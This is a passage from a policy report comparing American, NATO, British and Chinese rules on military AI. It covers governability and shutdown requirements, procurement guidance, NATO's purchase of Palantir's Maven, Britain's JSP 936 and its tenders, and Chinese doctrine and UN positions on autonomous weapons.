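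| Stopping | Governable: AI fulfills its intended functions, and there is a way to switch it off if it misbehaves | Governability: similar, with "appropriate human-machine interaction" added |

The governable principle is the most relevant to override. It commits the Pentagon to AI that can notice and avoid effects nobody intended, and to having a way to "disengage or deactivate" a system in use if it starts to misbehave. This covers stopping a system but not correcting it or taking it over. The principle sets no time limit and doesn't specify who must be able to give the order. An operator who shuts down a drone within two seconds meets the requirement, and a headquarters that withdraws a faulty planning tool a week later arguably does too. The duty to detect unintended consequences is harder to meet, especially with an agent that delays its reports.

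According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the board accepted that people could not be "in the loop" all the time, and recommended systems that can disengage or deactivate automatically when they start to go off course. The adopted text is less specific, leaving open whether a person or the machine does the stopping. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said most of the changes to the board's wording came from lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The omission matters when a drone is jammed, because an automatic cutoff could still work if an operator's command can't get through. Developers can still build an automatic cutoff, but a buyer can't cite the principle to demand one.

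NATO uses even looser wording. It asks for the ability "to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", so switching the system off is only one option. A system that warned its operator and returned to manual control could meet this requirement.

Both sets of principles address governments and place no duty on suppliers. The American text describes what the department and its personnel will do, and the NATO text records what "Allies and NATO" commit to.

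### How the Pentagon turned principles into questions

The Defense Innovation Unit, a buying office separate from the similarly named advisory panel, began working the principles into its contracts for commercial prototypes in March 2020. In November 2021 it published guidelines written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI, described them as "a step-by-step framework" for companies and officials (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*).

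The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment. The unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* says that suppliers, their partners in the department and the unit's own program managers "must" address the worksheets' questions at each stage. In VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021), a spokesperson for the unit said the guidelines were "highly prescriptive", unlike most ethics guidelines.

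The principles prescribe procedure, requiring a company to address certain questions without requiring particular answers. For example, a program manager might ask how the army would shut down an image classifier that began to label ambulances as supply trucks. The company might reply that it would withdraw the model in its next software release, two weeks later. That reply addresses the question, but the program manager decides whether two weeks is acceptable, and can either write a shorter limit into the contract or accept the answer.

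Dunnmon told Federal News Network that the guidelines were "certainly aimed at DIU specifically", though he hoped that others would use them.

In November 2023, the US Department of Defense released its *Responsible AI Toolkit* for use across the department. It consists mainly of assessment questions to answer throughout a project's life and tools that help teams answer them. For example, the department asks teams to describe their talks with the official who can authorize the software to operate. It also asks for "statements of concern", which can be as short as a sentence or two, each with an estimate of impact and likelihood. A company that supplies software for ranking possible targets might write that the rankings could rest on stale data, with a high impact and a moderate likelihood. The team can then track the risk, but it still has no limit on the age of the data to hold the company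 to.

The Pentagon promoted the toolkit partly as a way to buy AI faster. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists removing barriers to adoption among the toolkit's purposes, along with winning the trust of industry, the public and allies. *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, a slide deck from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that the Pentagon cleared for release to South Korea, warns of the risks of innovating too slowly. Breaking Defense reported that by late 2024 the Pentagon had published or was preparing versions of the toolkit for defense officials, intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and foreign allies.

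Suppliers knew about these questions from *RAI Toolkit* (Robinson and Hanna, 2023), a briefing for contractors who wanted to work with the AI office. A company that expects such questions may well design its product so that it can answer them well, so the toolkit could affect what companies build without binding them. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, judged the principles "not sufficient" to carry responsible AI from development through acquisition to operations, and called for standard definitions as a first step. That criticism holds especially for contracts, because different program offices can interpret "governable" and "reliable" differently.

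### The principles after January 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it. As of 5 December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the 2020 principles.

The websites are weak evidence either way. The department's 2020 announcement now carries a general site banner placing it in a "historical collection", which does not reflect a decision about the principles. In July 2026, CDAO's *Responsible AI* still included a question for project teams about how they would align their systems with the ethical principles, and it recommended the toolkit. But the page also still used the name "DoD" months after the department had changed its name, so it may have survived only because nobody had updated it.

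Directive 3000.09 gives the principles firmer support because its 2023 text includes them. As long as that text remains in force, officials who buy autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons must follow them. For software outside the directive, such as a planning assistant, the principles rest on memoranda and guidance, which the department could have narrowed in response to the January order without telling the public.

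### What NATO said about autonomy

NATO's 2021 strategy did not treat autonomy separately. In September 2022, Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* (2022) reported that a new document would include moral and ethical guidelines on autonomous technologies. Defense ministers endorsed the Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022.

In the published text of its plan, NATO mostly applies rules it already had. The six principles cover autonomous systems that use AI, and the alliance promises to align with the guiding principles that parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed in 2019, which affirm that humanitarian law applies to all weapons. The rest of the plan sets aims for members, who should develop a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, manage "different levels of autonomy" together, and adopt common standards and doctrine. The plan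 does not define the levels, so a developer can't tell from it which decisions NATO would leave to a machine.

One of NATO's technical standards, STANAG 4586, sets out five levels of interoperability for systems that control uncrewed aircraft. A STANAG, or standardization agreement, is a standard that member states agree to put into practice, usually so that their equipment works together. At the first level, a ground station receives data from a drone indirectly, and at the second it receives data directly. At the third level it can control the drone's camera or other payload, at the fourth it can fly the drone, and at the fifth it can also launch and recover it. A supplier could fail this standard, since a ground station that can't turn the camera doesn't reach the third level. But the levels measure how much of the drone a ground station can command, and they set no limit on what the drone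 may decide for itself.

NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that companies develop new products faster than the alliance can buy them, integrate them and revise the relevant doctrine.

### The certification standard

NATO planned to turn its principles into a certification standard for responsible AI that companies could be assessed against. In October 2022, ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member state. The board started work on the standard at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to be ready by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help both industry and public institutions, and to translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

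The standard doesn't appear to exist yet. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, described the board's work in May 2024 but listed no finished standard. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated on 9 November 2026, includes a long timeline that records the start of work on the standard but not its completion. The board may have issued a standard to NATO staff without publishing it, but that would be of little help to industry.

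NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued". Member states, which carry out almost all of the alliance's weapons and equipment programs, may choose whether to take up the board's work. NATO describes the standard as a "process standard", which normally means that it checks how an organization develops and manages AI rather than how the product behaves. It might require a company to document its tests of a stop command, for example, and a company with a slow stop command could pass if its records were excellent. Until the standard is issued, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles.

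NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024 that puts much more emphasis on generative AI, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO kept the six principles and added plans for applying them, including assessment templates and a network of test centers. Testing facilities should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles, but NATO only encourages industry to build systems that follow them.

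The revised strategy also distinguishes AI that performs specific tasks from multi-purpose "frontier" models, but it leaves unchanged the reliability principle, under which AI should have "explicit, well-defined use cases". A mine detector has a well-defined use case, but a language model that staff officers can ask about anything does not, unless somebody restricts what they may ask.

Suppliers may receive another kind of approval sooner. Under the 2025 action plan, NATO is to award "Innovation Badges" to products that have passed tests in its test centers or exercises. The badges indicate how mature and ready a product is. The plan requires members to follow the principles when they adopt new technology, but it doesn't make the principles a criterion for a badge. It also urges members to accept more risk in procurement and to move away from "requirements-based" buying toward describing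 a problem and inviting solutions, much as the Pentagon has done. If buyers write fewer detailed requirements, they will have fewer documents in which they could turn a principle into a requirement.

### Buying Maven

Maven combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield. For example, it might match a radar track, a satellite photograph and an intercepted radio message to the same missile launcher, show the launcher on a map and help staff propose it as a target. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages the system for the Pentagon, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*.

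The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that it took six months to go from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making this one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history. Staff must therefore have outlined the requirement in about September 2024, two months after leaders endorsed the revised AI strategy. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), the analyst Noah Sylvia called the speed "insane by defence standards", since buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years.

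NATO saved time by not holding a competition for the Maven contract. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that nine NATO countries were already using Maven. NATO did not officially test Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise, for technical reasons.

NATO has not published the requirement or the contract. The agency's announcement lists Maven's uses, including "intelligence fusion and targeting", planning and faster decisions. It describes the use of AI as safe and secure but refers to none of the six principles. In 2021 NATO also promised risk or impact assessments before deploying AI, and the announcement mentions none for Maven. These omissions are weak evidence that the principles played no part, because press releases rarely list contract terms.

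In June 2026, Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) states that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, but SHAPE did not list them. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Colonel Arnel David, the director of NATO's Maven task force, named two standards that the system meets, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. These cover the labels that show how secret a piece of data is and how software attaches those labels to the data. A supplier can fail to meet these standards, but a system that meets both could still recommend a hospital as a target.

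Much of the testing came after the purchase. The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO's large headquarters exercises, called the use of Maven in a 2025 exercise a crucial step toward full operational capability. Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO officer, wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints, and told Janes after the purchase that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", which suggests that Maven's predictability was still limited.

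Maven has also kept changing. Rozouvan reported that more than 50 applications went into use on it during 2025. It can run any AI model, including ones from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. A model's developer may have no contract with NATO, so even a firm clause on governability in Palantir's contract would affect that developer only if Palantir passed the clause on. In June 2026 NATO's security accreditation board cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network, which Colonel David took as authorization to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". That is hard to reconcile with "well-defined use cases", though the accreditation deals with security and NATO may define the permitted uses elsewhere.

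### Two readings of the purchase

The principles may have shaped the purchase through shared expectations, without appearing in the contract. The Pentagon was already a Maven customer, and its principles closely matched NATO's, as did the general commitments of the nine NATO countries that used the system. Palantir could expect all of these customers to ask who had used the software, how it had reached a result and how to shut it down. It therefore had good reason to build in audit logs and access controls before anyone required them. NATO and the Pentagon both had common ground in mind when they presented their work on responsible AI as a way to help allied forces operate together.

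A skeptic would reply that the principles commit governments but bind no supplier. The certification standard that could have turned them into conditions for suppliers was not available when NATO bought Maven. NATO also held no competition, so no rival could have beaten Palantir by offering a more governable product. Its bargaining position was weak as well. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the command responsible for modernizing the alliance's forces, told POLITICO that Europe had no viable alternative to Palantir's system, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*.

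The public evidence favors the skeptic, because no published document contains a principle that Palantir could have failed to meet. The unpublished contract could contain one. Shared expectations may still have influenced Maven's design, but showing this would require identifying a feature that Palantir added or changed because of the principles. Audit logs and access controls aren't enough, because military security rules and ordinary business customers also call for them.

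### Who can switch Maven off

European governments have been more vocal about whether a supplier, or the supplier's government, can deactivate a system that is working well. NATO's principles do not mention this form of override. The governability principle requires a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves.

In October 2026 Ukraine reported that restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped its terminals from working on fast-moving platforms. This hampered the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, but American officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave other explanations. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, then told Reuters that neither his company nor the US government could switch off Maven (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot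 shut off NATO AI system as Europeans fear*). "There are no kill switches," he said. Customers could also run the software without Palantir staff.

Mosley has an interest in saying so, and not everyone is reassured. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database.

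This concern is easier to turn into a requirement than governability is. A buyer can ask for software that keeps running on the buyer's own servers with every outside connection cut, and testers can check this by cutting the connections. Colonel David has similarly described NATO's version as NATO-owned software with NATO data on NATO servers. Such a test would not reveal every kind of dependence, because a supplier that can't switch a system off may still be able to withhold updates. The arrangement also creates a safety risk, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model on those servers can't withdraw the model and has to persuade NATO to switch it off.

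## The British rules on dependable AI in defence

NATO relies on its members to put its AI principles into practice. Britain adopted five principles of its own in June 2022, in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022): human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They largely overlap with NATO's six, but none of them requires a way to switch off AI that misbehaves. The responsibility principle comes closest, calling for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life.

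In Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the ministry turned these principles into duties for its staff. Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the directive, and Part 2 is guidance. JSP 936 applies to more kinds of AI than the American Directive 3000.09. It covers software that recognizes objects in surveillance images, tools that help plan operations and language models for personnel work. It leaves out search engines and low-risk uses of office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot.

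### How firm the duties are

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. But the ministry allows exceptions to the "musts". Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A separate clause on "tailoring" accepts that some AI can't meet every requirement, in which case the team must assess and manage the extra risk. A team buying a drone with gaps in its test record could therefore document the gaps, judge the risk tolerable and go ahead with the purchase. The team must not adopt AI at all if the problems with testing and evidence present too much risk, but the directive doesn't specify what level of risk is too high.

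The ministry also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, and most concepts could be delivered responsibly with enough care. JSP 936 therefore does not ban any class of autonomous weapon.

### Responsible officers and risk ratings

Each of the ministry's main organizations, such as the Army or the agency that buys equipment, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must make sure all the AI projects in their charge have checks on ethical and responsible use, and project leaders must tell the officer about medium- and high-risk projects. Every year, each organization's board must send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Large or ethically risky projects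 "should" also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's report on the officers' first year, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers don't test or certify anything.

Every project must have an ethical risk assessment at the start and again whenever a material change alters the risk. When applying the principles, teams must identify everyone the AI could affect, including the targets of military action. They must then give each use of AI a rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who approves the project.

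| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organization running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Whether senior officials review a British military AI project depends on its estimated risk, whereas in the United States it depends on the type of weapon. Under the British system, software that ranks soldiers for promotion could in principle go to a minister while an autonomous gun turret does not. JSP 936 singles out AI used in physical attacks for "special attention", but it is unclear whether teams must refer all such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit or only the riskiest.

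The rating should reflect the risk that remains once safeguards are "in place and working as intended". It can therefore depend on an override that nobody has tested. Suppose a team designs a turret with a stop button and rates the risk as moderate because it assumes the button will work. The Army could then approve the project before anyone had checked whether the button works under jamming.

JSP 936 does provide a slower form of override, requiring staff to withdraw a system in use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until the right level of management has reviewed it. The directive sets no deadline for this, and it never explicitly requires that an operator be able to stop a system while it runs.

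### What suppliers have to show

Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 reaches suppliers only through the officials it binds. The table shows the main items of evidence.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Define the operating conditions and performance targets, set bounds on behavior, and test at the edges of those conditions | Provide evidence that the tests covered enough of the conditions |
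| Failure | Analyze reasonable ways the AI could fail, and demonstrate safe behavior on inputs outside the design | Give adversaries as few openings for attack as is practicable |
| Human control | Record where people are involved and who is accountable, and analyze the split of work between people and AI in every mode | Have an expert check AI output that supports risky decisions |
| Changes after delivery | Test both old and new behavior after retraining, and monitor performance in use | Consider access to data, algorithms and models when writing the contract |

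The supplier of a camera system that spots drones might define its operating conditions as daylight, light rain and distances of up to two kilometers. The ministry's team would then need results at dusk and at exactly two kilometers, and evidence of what the software does in a snowstorm. The team also has to consider carefully whether the system should shut down safely or keep running despite a fault, but JSP 936 doesn't specify which.

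The directive sets no numerical targets either, but it requires teams to set their own and to demand more confidence in the results where failure would be more serious. If the AI replaces a person or older software, "at least as good as before" may be an acceptable target. This goes further than the NATO principles, because once a team has written into a contract that the camera shall detect 95% of drones, the supplier can fail to meet that target.

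The Ministry of Defence calls a system's behavior "reliable" if it achieves the intended outcome within acceptable limits, even if single outputs are hard to predict. It also acknowledges that a particular decision by a neural network may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. But testing works best when it resembles the conditions of use, which are hard to reproduce when an enemy is trying to fool the system.

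Three duties are aimed at suppliers. Officials must require them to demonstrate their competence, and to offer "compelling arguments" that any third-party software they use hasn't undermined confidence in the product. Someone must also document the origin of all the data used to train and test the AI, including data from third parties. A small company that builds a planning assistant on another firm's language model could struggle to do this, because it may not know what the model was trained on and the other firm may not tell it. Taken literally, the duty would rule out many commercial language models, although JSP 936 clearly expects the ministry to use some. Teams will probably have to rely on the tailoring clause.

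Contract terms "should consider" support throughout the system's life, with access to data, algorithms and models. This is the most important item for contracts, but because it is only a "should", an official can leave it out without breaking a rule. The ministry may then be unable to retrain the system or examine a fault without the supplier's help.

### Following human control into a tender

British policy rests on "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners prefer and the American directive avoids. People exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which the Ministry of Defence linked in 2025 to each person's legal obligations, from development through to use. Some of that involvement can therefore come long before a weapon is switched on, and the ministry doesn't take "meaningful human control" to mean that a person approves every attack.

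JSP 936 applies the principle by requiring teams to state, for every agreed use of a system, where people are involved and who is accountable. If the use changes, the team must re-examine how people exert control. A contract could easily include such a statement, for example "The turret shall not fire until an operator has approved the target".

Public tenders are much vaguer. In Project NYX, the Army is seeking a drone to fly alongside its Apache attack helicopters on missions that include strikes. The first public notice, Defence Equipment and Support's *Land Autonomous Collaborative Platform* (2025), describes the drone as "commanded not controlled". It neither cites JSP 936 nor specifies who approves a strike, though a rule on human approval may exist in documents that Defence Equipment and Support placed on the ministry's supplier portal instead of the public site. The notice lists support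 for the ministry's "development of autonomy standards" among the possible work, so the companies could help to write the standards that their own drones will have to meet. *UK downselects to four companies for Apache loyal wingman effort* (Jennings, 2026) reports that Anduril, BAE Systems, Tekever and Thales won contracts worth a combined £10 million in May 2026.

UK Defence Innovation's *Project PANOPTES* (2026) is a competition for defenses against drone swarms. It seeks a system, preferably built around a laser, that an Army vehicle can carry and that can operate autonomously. A prospective bidder asked which functions would be autonomous and where human authorization would remain. Officials answered that defeating several threats at once would probably require "man-on-the-loop" rather than "man-in-the-loop" control, because operators would otherwise be overloaded. Another bidder asked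 whether the system had to engage targets autonomously or could leave that authority elsewhere. Officials replied, "Either; as long as the asset can be protected."

These answers at least give a person a supervisory role, which is a start towards the statement that JSP 936 requires. But "probably" is too vague to test a supplier against, and the answers don't cover how quickly the supervisor must be able to stop the laser or what the laser should do if it loses its link to the supervisor. The first phase requires only an evidence-based development plan, so firmer terms could follow. No public British tender or contract yet appears to turn the duty on human control into a testable requirement.

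Performance is easier to test. In September 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which helps the ministry adopt AI, invited companies to enter object-recognition models for a swarm of autonomous drones. According to Stotles' *UK4 Notice* (2026), a copy of the tender, the centre would judge entrants on their models' performance, not on written proposals alone, so a model that misses vehicles can lose the competition. The notice mentions no equivalent test of whether an operator can call the swarm off.

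### Evidence on compliance

By October 2025, 17 organizations had nominated a responsible officer, but the Ministry of Defence still described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". All of the officers cited a shortage of qualified staff as a challenge in their statements, and organizations reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This conclusion is hard to check because the report doesn't give the number of systems that teams had assessed, exempted from requirements or withdrawn.

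Some of the tools came late. In July 2025, eight months after the directive's publication, the Ministry of Defence was still seeking outside help for a program that "will establish" clear assurance processes, according to its *Pipeline Notice DDAI 006 DAIC AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). Deloitte won that part of the work in December, according to the ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). Suppliers also had trouble finding out how officials would judge them. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, said that the ethical risk toolkit in Part 2 was not publicly available and told readers to ask their ministry contact. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects companies to design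 AI and provide evidence for it.

The most useful outside assessment, CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) by Di Cooke, found that the duties to monitor AI and reassess it after changes had not yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and don't cover training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Cooke also cites a 2025 inquiry by Parliament's Defence Committee, which found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. That finding concerns the ministry's capacity to apply its rules rather than its compliance with them, but if the ministry can't assess a supplier's evidence, it can do little to enforce JSP 936.

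The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. Cooke's 2026 analysis still used the 2024 wording.

### Are the rules too slow?

The government wants more autonomous military systems, and soon. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended that the Royal Air Force move to a mix of crewed, uncrewed and "increasingly autonomous platforms", as quoted in a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The ministry has also committed more than £1 billion to a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, which will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons to speed up operations, according to the Defence and Security Accelerator's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025). Since April 2026, software and AI have had a faster procurement route that is meant to take three months. Contracts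 worth more than £20 million used to take an average of six and a half years to award, according to CSIS.

JSP 936 seems to require a lot of work for a purchase that takes three months. A team would have to assess the ethical risk, get the right approval, check the data and test the system at the limits of its operating conditions, then test again after each retraining. The Army told the ministry that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". Before the directive was public, the ministry's ethics advisers had discussed how the process for urgent purchases might need to change if AI was involved, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

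The Ministry of Defence replies that clear rules speed up adoption, because teams and companies know what they have to show. It wants organizations to adapt their existing checks and manage each risk at the lowest suitable level, so that only novel, contentious or high-risk projects reach the highest level. It adds that weak assurance can cause delays as well as danger, because officials who don't know how far to trust a system may field it too late.

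This argument is reasonable for a low-risk tool, such as one that sorts maintenance records. It is less convincing for a weapon whose software changes every few weeks, and the ministry has published no figures on how long its checks take. The greater danger may be that a team under time pressure, such as one with three months to buy something, can use the tailoring clause to postpone the difficult tests.

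Cooke proposes a quicker route for routine updates. Retraining a drone detector on new images from the same front would get a shorter check, while a new type of model or a new kind of mission would still need the full one. Contracts would specify what triggers retraining and who decides on it. That would give a supplier a clear duty after delivery, provided the ministry can define "routine" tightly enough to stop companies from passing off major changes as minor ones.

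## Chinese military writing on AI and what Chinese tenders ask for

Britain and the United States publish their main rules on military AI, so outsiders can compare the rules with tenders. China keeps most of its binding military rules secret, so outsiders have to infer them from textbooks, newspapers, journals and diplomatic papers. But China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes thousands of tenders for AI, and some are much more specific than any doctrine it has released.

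### Which texts count as doctrine

The PLA's operational regulations are its doctrine in the strict sense. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, issues them. In November 2020 state media announced a trial outline for joint operations, but the commission did not release the text, so outsiders can't check what it requires of AI.

Academy textbooks are the next best evidence. Western analysts most often quote the *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University have each published books under that title, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, has translated the 2020 edition. These books are a good guide to how the PLA thinks about war because officers study them, but they change slowly and are not orders.

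*PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, reacts faster. Its editorials follow the leadership's line. Signed articles are weaker evidence of official policy, because a researcher who calls for robots that attack by themselves may be arguing for a policy that the commission hasn't adopted. A theme deserves more weight if several authors repeat it over months and it then appears in an official plan.

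White papers and five-year plans have the leadership's full authority but contain little detail. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice". Its researchers also read journal articles by officers, defense engineers and academics. These articles show what specialists are debating, but the writers may have no influence and no access to secret programs. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, adds that censorship, including self-censorship, may have removed some of the franker views.

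### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, "informatization" connects them through networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and striking. In a 2017 speech, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 called for faster progress on all three phases together.

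In "system destruction warfare", the PLA tries to paralyze an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together. Against an aircraft carrier group, it might attack the satellites, radars and data links that let the ships coordinate. "Multi-domain precision warfare", which the Pentagon considers China's core operational concept, uses AI to help find and strike those weak points. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects both concepts to the PLA's belief that information decides modern wars. A developer could infer that the PLA wants software that combines data from many sensors and finds important targets quickly.

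Neither concept specifies who must approve an attack. In 2024 Bresnick wrote that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on precisely how AI fits into them, and that definitions of intelligentized warfare remained "purposefully vague". China therefore has no known public counterpart to the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is itself vague.

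### Human command and machine execution

Chinese writers often describe a division of labor in which people command and machines execute, but this leaves unclear where command ends and execution begins. Suppose a commander orders a drone swarm to blind the air defenses around a port, and the swarm chooses which radars to hit and in what order. This fits the description even though no person has approved any of the targets. The phrase "human in the loop", which American officials use, is ambiguous in the same way.

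Jamming makes the boundary more important. Some writers in Bresnick's study worry that an enemy will cut the links between drones and their ground stations, and that underwater vehicles can hardly communicate. Some recommend more autonomy so that the machines can continue alone, while others recommend better networks. The choice affects whether operators can override a drone, because a stronger network can carry a stop command, but a drone working without a link may never receive one.

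Bresnick began with 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59. The writers complained that neural networks are hard to explain, which makes their behavior hard to predict. Some warned that losing control of an AI system could escalate a war. They also pointed out that no set of trials can cover every situation in a future war and that the PLA lacked standards for evaluating intelligent weapons. China hasn't fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Researchers at a naval academy reported that some of the data it does have is still on paper.

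American and British officials have similar doubts. The Chinese authors' doubts seem sincere, since they were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists, and more than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so the sample can't show how common such doubts are. Several of his search terms also concerned nuclear weapons and strategic stability, which may have brought in more cautious authors.

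The PLA's interest in large language models has since revived the debate. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) reviewed PLA research on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, praised the models for running on modest Chinese chips. Other researchers found that one model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also found that tests had used small samples. Some also feared that "black-box" reasoning would weaken human oversight and make it hard to hold anyone accountable for a lethal attack.

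Supporters proposed securing the models with "federated verification", watermarks for tracing a model, and stronger login checks. These measures would help against theft and tampering, but an officer who had logged in properly would still not know why the model had chosen a certain target.

The PLA also has its own reason to rely on AI. In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI advice in place of the judgment of weak, inexperienced officers. This is an inference by American analysts, and leaders who distrust their officers may be equally unwilling to trust software they can't inspect. They might want a firm override for headquarters and much less discretion for officers in the field.

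Other evidence suggests that the doubts haven't stopped the research. CSET found in an earlier study that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while military-affiliated laboratories worked on AI for target recognition and fire control. *The Diplomat* has reported on PLA-linked research into lethal swarms for urban warfare, perhaps in Taiwan. According to *Machines in the Alleyways*, CSET's summary of that article, the swarms are meant to strike with minimal human oversight.

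### What China tells the United Nations

China's diplomats have been more explicit than its military. In a paper submitted to UN talks in April 2018, they listed five traits of a lethal autonomous weapon. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the list. For each trait, the right-hand column below gives an example of a weapon that would lack it.

| Trait | Meaning in the Chinese paper | A weapon without the trait |
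|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload large enough to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone that its operator redirects on the way |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | A drone with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | A missile that attacks only a certain type of warship |
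| Evolution | It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities | A drone whose software stays fixed until engineers retrain it |

The Chinese definition is very narrow if a weapon must have all five traits, which is the most natural reading. Lawfare also noted its many exclusions. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already break the laws of war, and few commanders would want one that they couldn't stop. The American definition is much broader and would cover an air-to-air missile that selected its own targets after launch. The Chinese definition wouldn't cover that missile if it attacked only enemy aircraft and didn't learn in flight.

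The fifth trait is unusual because it describes a machine whose behavior drifts from what its makers intended, a central worry in alignment research. But it covers only learning that happens while the weapon is in use. If a developer retrained a drone every week on new combat footage, the drone would not "evolve" in this sense, however much its behavior changed.

China also called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons in April 2018, but its delegation stressed that the ban would cover only their use, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Companies could still have developed them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

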